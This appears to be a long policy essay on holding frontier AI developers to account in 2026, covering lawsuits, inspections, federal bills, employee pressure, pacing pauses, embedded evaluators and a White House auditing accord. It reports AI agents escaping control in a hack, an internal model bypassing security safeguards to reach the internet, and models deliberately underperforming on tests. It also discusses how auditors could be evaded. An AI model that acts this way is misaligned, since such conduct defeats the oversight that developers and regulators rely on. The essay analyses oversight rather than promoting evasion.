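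General consumer law can lead to larger fines than a statute written for AI. California's unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count violations by the number of misleading messages or the number of people who received them. California courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in a case about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At the full $2,500, 240,000 violations would produce a $600 million fine. A 50 per cent chance of that fine would mean an expected loss equal to Thornbury's gain from skipping the delay.

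These cases can take many years. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000, largely on a nuisance theory, and settled for $305 million in 2019. A manager deciding whether to test an AI model this month is unlikely to think much about a judgment in the 2040s. An early injunction would threaten OpenAI more, because the company would have to change its testing while the case continued.

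Four nonprofit groups asked for an injunction a few days before Bonta did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, so it avoids the objection that OpenAI is being singled out. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be hard for groups that none of the agents attacked. Federal regulators may also act. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

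### What changed after the ChatGPT suits

The best evidence that a lawsuit can change a product is a private suit over a teenager's suicide. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. The same day, OpenAI wrote that it would soon introduce parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. The controls let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child could not use ChatGPT, and receive a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress.

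That September, Bonta, who had also pressed OpenAI about children's safety, said he was "encouraged" by its response (quoted in Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). OpenAI had probably started work on the controls before the suit, since it announced them so quickly. But the timing suggests that the suit, the publicity and the attorney general's pressure together led it to launch them sooner.

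Parental controls required little sacrifice from OpenAI, because parents have to turn them on. Its other restrictions required more. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He also announced in that message that OpenAI would relax the restrictions for adults, so part of the change was temporary. The state suits of 2026 allege that ChatGPT still endangered children a year later.

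A lawsuit like this one works best when a particular person has been hurt and a visible feature might have prevented it. OpenAI could read the Raines' complaint and see roughly what to build. A risk that has not yet killed anyone has no plaintiff like the Raines. After a catastrophe, the damages might exceed what any company could pay, and any harm beyond that point would add nothing to the deterrent.

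Charity law gave officials more leverage over OpenAI than any fine has. The company wanted to remove its for-profit business from the control of its nonprofit parent, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. When it restructured that October, the attorneys general obtained commitments, including one to keep a safety committee with the power to halt a release. OpenAI gave up part of an important plan because going ahead over the officials' objections was too risky. The officials may never get that opportunity again, because few companies need permission to restructure a charity.

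### Inspections before anyone is hurt

Lawsuits come after harm, and a subpoena yields only what the company hands over. An inspector can visit before an accident and look at the workplace directly. It is hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries, because inspectors often visit places that have just had an unusually bad year, and injuries there would tend to fall afterwards even without a visit.

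Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some sites in dangerous industries for inspection, so the researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

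This is much better evidence than anything available on frontier AI. It shows that a government visit can change behaviour without ruining the business. It also suggests that fines need not be huge, since fines for ordinary workplace hazards are usually small. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can order the owner to fit a guard and can return to check.

AI oversight lacks several conditions that helped those inspectors. They had long-established standards and could recognise an unguarded saw, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is hiding its aims. Injuries are also common enough that researchers could measure a 9.4 per cent change. Nobody can measure a similar change in the risk of an event that has never happened, and about nine frontier developers are too few for a randomised trial.

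An effect of that size would also be too small to protect against the worst risks. If inspections had prevented 9.4 per cent of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control, about 72 would still have happened. The reduction would be worth having if each incident were minor, but a single one of the remaining 72 might cause a disaster.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has considered letting federal officials employ inspectors and stop a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

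| Proposal | Power over developers | When the power applies | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluation and blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | When officials find a model dangerous | Introduced on 23 July, since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval of advanced models | Before release | Not law |
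| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | During development and before internal use; most measures would start after 18 months | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so many state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. This definition would have removed one obstacle to reporting the Hugging Face hack, although the draft also left out the category for deceptive models.

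Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The July bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, which should please safety advocates but removes something the industry wanted in return.

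The power to block a model's release would change Thornbury's calculation far more than SB 53 does. The company loses about $10 million for each day its new model is off the market, so a 90-day block would cost it $900 million, starting immediately. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find the danger and act on it without binding standards to cite. The MONITOR Act would instead require the developer to get officials' approval before releasing an advanced model. That rule would be harder to evade, but a slow or understaffed regulator could delay a safe model.

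The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three designed mainly to address the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Under it, evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the first unauthorised traffic in May. Hugging Face would also have had a clearer claim for damages, though the claim might have been modest because the agents did limited financial harm. The larger weakness is that most of the bill's measures would not begin until July 2028 if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027.

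None of the three is likely to pass that soon. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. California's SB 53 already allows for a federal law on incident reporting. The state's emergency office may accept federal incident reports in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

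## Can outside experts and employees change a developer's decisions?

Experts and employees rely on evidence, publicity, threats to resign and advice to officials, because they cannot fine a developer or block its models. Which of these works depends on why managers are making the wrong decision. Evidence may be enough if managers want to avoid a harm but have underestimated it. If they know about the harm and accept it, publicity can put pressure on them by driving away customers and recruits. The effect of a threat to resign depends on how hard the person is to replace and how many colleagues would follow. Advice to officials can have the largest effect, because officials can give orders. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 helped cause a 19-day shutdown, and no open letter has had a comparable effect.

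### What the signatories wanted

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, then launched xAI that July. No developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not offer this as a concession.

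Dario Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that nobody knew what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. He compares aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but companies could have used six months to improve their security and agree on how to report incidents, both of which caused trouble in 2026.

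A statement in October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The developers continued their work, and a year later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, although they now wanted limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

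The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, worked for the developers themselves. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 names, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher count the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder pointed out, they did not ask anyone to stop or pause, and they disagreed about much else.

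The employees' open letter asked nothing of their employers. The signatories addressed Washington because they believed competition kept any single company from slowing down alone. Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter put no pressure on Amodei, who was happy to sign it, but it may have put some on the government. By November the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, though this was a small part of what the signatories wanted and they may have had nothing to do with it.

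### Threats to resign

Employees of AI companies can be powerful when nearly all of them want the same thing. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated. He returned within five days. The employees were defending a popular chief executive and, in many cases, the value of their own shares, so the episode shows how much leverage staff have but not that they would use it for safety.

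In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to that. The resignations attracted a great deal of attention, but OpenAI dissolved the team instead of giving it the promised computing power.

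Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The protest did constrain the company, which gave up military work it had been pursuing, but Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. A year later, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

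The staff who won in 2018 and 2023 made a specific demand that their employer could grant by itself, and they were willing to be identified. In the copy of the July 2026 list, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but an anonymous signature can't work as a threat to resign because managers don't know whom they would lose.

Recruits also have some influence. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible because AI talent is scarce, though Amodei benefits from the story and doesn't say which practices spread this way.

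### Which companies slowed down

OpenAI was the first to slow down. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face hack and to early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework.

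The employees' letter had appeared three weeks earlier, but neither cause of the slowdown was a petition. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, so the slowdown didn't delay that model for long.

That week Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this to resignations, former researchers' viral warnings and the disclosures about escaped agents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve its customers.

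Amodei published his September essay a day or two later. He wanted to slow down because AI was accelerating AI research and because the agents in the Hugging Face hack had behaved, in his words, like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He relied on METR's investigation for the agents' behaviour, so outside experts had at least supplied evidence that a chief executive found convincing.

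Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei expected some agreements between companies to need government help for legal reasons, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

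Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported the call. Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both of OpenAI's slowdowns therefore followed something its own models had done.

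*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports mixed reactions from policymakers. Dave Karpf, who studies technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

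### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its own next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that build stronger models to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

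Six weeks is nearly half of the longest lead any model has held since GPT-4's, so the sacrifice could be substantial. The sacrifice would be smaller if staff keep improving existing models in the meantime. Outsiders also can't tell whether the chips and data would have been ready in November.

It is harder to judge whether anyone outside management caused the delay. It followed four months of pressure, including the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but Amodei had signed the letter and was campaigning for slower progress himself. The delay looks more like a decision by managers who found the evidence convincing than a concession to pressure. That is still a success for persuasion, but it doesn't show what would happen at a company whose managers disagreed. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. An extension would cost more and would be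 better evidence that the standard had changed.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry and attributes the difference to competition and investors. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before.

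Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve alignment. However, the wait sets a precedent for restricting internal use, and Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also stresses that the company is making other sacrifices at the same time, such as reassigning researchers.

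Amodei wants Congress to make all developers take similar measures. His November legislative plan covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods and government power over the pace of development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, and one presidential adviser called the plan regulatory capture.

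| Source of pressure | What people asked for | What developers did | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | An end to Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge on weapons, which it dropped in 2025 | Military work for some years |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training stronger models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hugging Face hack and Astra's test results, summer 2026 | No specific request | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | Some training time |
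| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help in developing tools for pacing | OpenAI and Amodei endorsed it | Nothing directly |
| Amodei's September call | Embedded evaluators, then coordination | Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators | Staff time and unwelcome findings |
| Amodei's November plan | Legislation, including waits of 60 to 90 days | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and announced its training delay | At least six weeks before the next model, and over 100 staff reassigned |

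### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two developers of tools for examining how models work, Transluce and Goodfire. All four have an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, since a warning published after a launch can no longer affect the launch.

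METR has already used its right to publish. Its November review found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. An evaluator that depends on a company for access might have left that out. But when METR separately estimated the acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusion but not check it.

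It is hard to find a decision that these evaluators changed. The best candidate came on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, when Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. But Anthropic based this on what it expected of future models, not on the observed acceleration that METR had measured. METR may have influenced the decision, but so may Anthropic's lawyers, because a company about to sell shares can be sued for leaving out something important.

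The evaluators could at least help settle such questions. Someone with an employee's access could find out whether the data centre was ready for pretraining in November and when managers first discussed a delay. If METR published a dated account of that decision, outsiders would know much more about whether Anthropic gave anything up.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Anthropic's waiting period and the evaluators' access are both voluntary, and companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

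A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between the best available practices and the median company was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the scores were 75 and 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These practices need no scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why they are missing.

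Stelling and colleagues measured what companies promised in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. Their finding that the promises are vague is more troubling, because nobody can catch a company breaking a vague promise. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would act "as appropriate", and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

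In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments, which the first companies accepted in 2023. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, but the average was 53. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so some of the 11 may have had good security that they didn't disclose. Even so, three years after companies began making these commitments, weight security was still one of Anthropic's two reasons for postponing a model.

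Companies also rewrite promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights.

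A company may revise a requirement because the original was a poor one. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies often changed their frameworks without explaining why, so outsiders can't tell a correction from an excuse. The timing of Anthropic's change invites suspicion, because the company learned how hard the standard was to meet just as it wanted to release the model.

### Whom the developer has to satisfy

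Even when pressure gets a developer to spend money on safety, the developer may spend it badly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains this in terms of whom the developer needs to satisfy. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

A developer bargaining with well-informed staff who could resign might agree to fund changes up to some total cost and let the staff choose them. The staff would pick the changes that reduce risk most for the money, and because they work there, they could see whether managers follow through. A larger budget would then reduce risk further, and so would research that makes safeguards cheaper.

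If the developer is instead trying to placate people who know less, such as the public, a regulator or poorly informed employees, it looks for the easiest way to satisfy them. An outside assessor may have the same problem, because it has to focus on points it can justify to its audience. A lawmaker has to choose safeguards in advance, favour those an inspector can verify, and defend them against lobbyists.

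The invented company Calder could adopt any of four measures. The figures are made up, and the last column gives the points each measure would earn with a worried public.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in the risk of disaster | Public approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI agents working inside the company | $20 million | 8% | 10 |
| Protect the weights better | $40 million | 10% | 15 |
| Make the chatbot refuse more questions | $30 million | 1% | 40 |
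| Hold a safety summit | $10 million | 0% | 30 |

If informed staff win a budget of $60 million, they choose monitoring and better protection for the weights, which together cut the risk by about 18 per cent. If Calder instead needs 60 points of public approval, its cheapest choice is the stricter chatbot and the summit, which together cost $40 million and cut the risk by 1 per cent. More public pressure may not help much. The same two measures earn 70 points, so Calder wouldn't have to change anything if the public demanded that many.

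Redwood Research suggests two remedies. People who care about safety can try to steer a company's general wish to look responsible towards measures that work. Or they can campaign for particular measures, chosen partly for how easy they are to explain and verify, as well as for what they cost the developer. A cheap safeguard that outsiders don't understand may be harder to win than an expensive one that is easy to explain.

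The argument supports employee pressure only if employees want what the public would want. Many own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to dislike an expensive delay. They may also hold unusual views about the future. Lotz cites a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems, a position Amodei has rejected. Employees with that view could be well informed and still bargain for things the public would not want.

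The 2026 letter doesn't test the argument, because its signatories asked their employers for nothing. They could have asked them to publish a specific figure, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing. Managers might have refused, but if they had published a figure, many of the signatories could have told whether it was true.

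## Can auditors hired by developers hold them to account?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. It commits each company to having:

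- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

A company that ignores all four measures faces no penalty, though Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

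The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment about the board is softer, since the companies "aim" to hold a committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

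The order of these deadlines is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to write the standards it will be audited against. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps comply by naming an organisation they already work with, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. Anthropic already has METR's staff working inside the company, and OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors.

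### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't set an audit standard or specify what an auditor may see or whether anyone publishes the results. After a bad finding, it specifies only that the board makes sure managers deal with it. An auditor who finds a serious fault therefore reports it to the company's own directors, who don't have to tell anyone outside the company if they disagree.

Officials could still react informally, as they did to Fable 5 in June, but they would first have to learn of the finding.

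Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also fails to specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work.

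*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, makes the related argument that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers earn their living in this market. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers from rules that demanded accreditation. Their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell audits, and some of that evidence supports them.

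### An audit, step by step

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how an audit should work. It proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information. Its authors aren't disinterested either, since several work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Suppose Thornbury, the invented company with revenue of $100 million a day, hires an auditor under the accord. Thornbury sells a chatbot, and its staff use a stronger, unreleased model to write code.

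Thornbury and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope, meaning which risks and systems it covers. The easiest way for Thornbury to weaken the audit is to offer only the chatbot, which it has spent years making well-behaved. The auditor's conclusion could then be correct about the chatbot but mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. They propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and letting the auditor widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. Otherwise a company could pass because security around its public product is excellent, even though the weights of its best model are poorly protected.

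**Access.** In a basic audit, the auditor sends questions to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. A deeper audit adds training logs, records of computing use and interviews with staff. Thornbury can delay these, black out passages or supply only documents that employees wrote with an auditor in mind. It may also genuinely fear leaks, a risk it can reduce by having auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as accountants sometimes do, but an auditor who hopes for another contract may be reluctant to.

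**Testing.** The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries to break the safeguards and repeats some of the company's own experiments. Thornbury could train the model on the test questions, so auditors try to keep them secret and may include distinctive text in them that would later reveal whether a model had learned them. Thornbury could also submit a safer version than the one it sells, or relax a filter the week after the audit. Even if Thornbury doesn't intend it, a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

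**Opinion.** The auditor writes a report with its conclusions and how confident it is in them. Thornbury should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, but it can use the same opportunity to press for gentler wording. It can also publish a flattering summary. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by recording the company's objections and by stating one of four levels of assurance in every report:

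| Level of assurance | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud and faults outside the sample |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
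| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 could be achieved by mid-2026, but that levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

Cost is a poor excuse for choosing the lowest level of audit. A level 1 audit would cost Thornbury between four and nine minutes of revenue. A clean report means much less at level 1, where the auditor largely trusts the company's statements and would probably never learn about a model that managers wanted to hide. The accord doesn't require any particular level, so Thornbury could announce that it had passed an independent audit, and few readers would know how little the auditor had examined.

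Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor's favourable conclusion lapses when the company changes the system it was based on. The board and senior executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases, and outsiders get a shorter version. None of this obliges Thornbury to act on a bad finding. A 30-day delay would still cost it $300 million, so managers have a strong reason to launch anyway, promise to fix the problem later and find a more agreeable auditor next year.

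### The auditor's incentives

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a financial reason to soften a bad report when

*q* × *f* > *p* × *R*

where *q* is the chance that a harsh report will lose it the client, *f* is what that client would have paid in future, *p* is the chance that someone will expose a softened report, and *R* is all the future income the auditor would lose if that happened.

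Suppose Thornbury would pay its auditor $1 million a year for five years, but has an 80 per cent chance of dropping the auditor if criticised. A critical report would then cost the auditor $4 million on average. If the auditor has nine other clients of the same size and would lose all ten if caught softening the report, getting caught would cost it $50 million. Softening the report would therefore be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below 8 per cent. If Thornbury were its only client, getting caught would cost $5 million, and softening the report would be profitable at any chance below 80 per cent.

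Auditors are safer from pressure when no single client supplies much of their fees. Professional rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay within that limit, because even a firm that worked for all six signatories and nobody else would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each, if they paid equally.

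Auditors care about more than money. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report even though it depended on the company for access. But the accord lets each developer choose its auditor, so a developer that dislikes criticism can choose someone else.

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit and to observe a waiting period when moving between auditing those companies and working for them. They doubt that this is enough, and call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. If the six signatories keep to their timetable, they will all have hired auditors by then and will be paying them directly.

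### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives would change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm that the plant hires and pays. No firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, no team may take on more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator can decertify a firm that files false reports.

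Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this system had largely broken down. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. They left about half under the existing system. At the other 233 they made four changes:

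- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

They also sent the engineers to some of the plants still using the old system, to check how honest its auditors were. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal standard.

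The four changes cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others, a moderate drop relative to how much readings varied between plants. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Limiting the effect of a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

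The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Under the accord, an honest auditor of Thornbury would have nobody with the power to impose such penalties to report to.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think some would fail alone. For example, a plant that still chose its own auditor could keep looking for a lenient one, no matter who paid the fee. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy incentive mattered by itself.

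AI auditors would be harder to check in the same way because they seldom have a fixed limit to measure against, like the one for airborne particles. A second team could still repeat a fifth of an auditor's tests for hacking or biological weapons if it used the same version of the model. Repeating a judgement about whether managers take warnings seriously would be harder.

### Assignment by a public body

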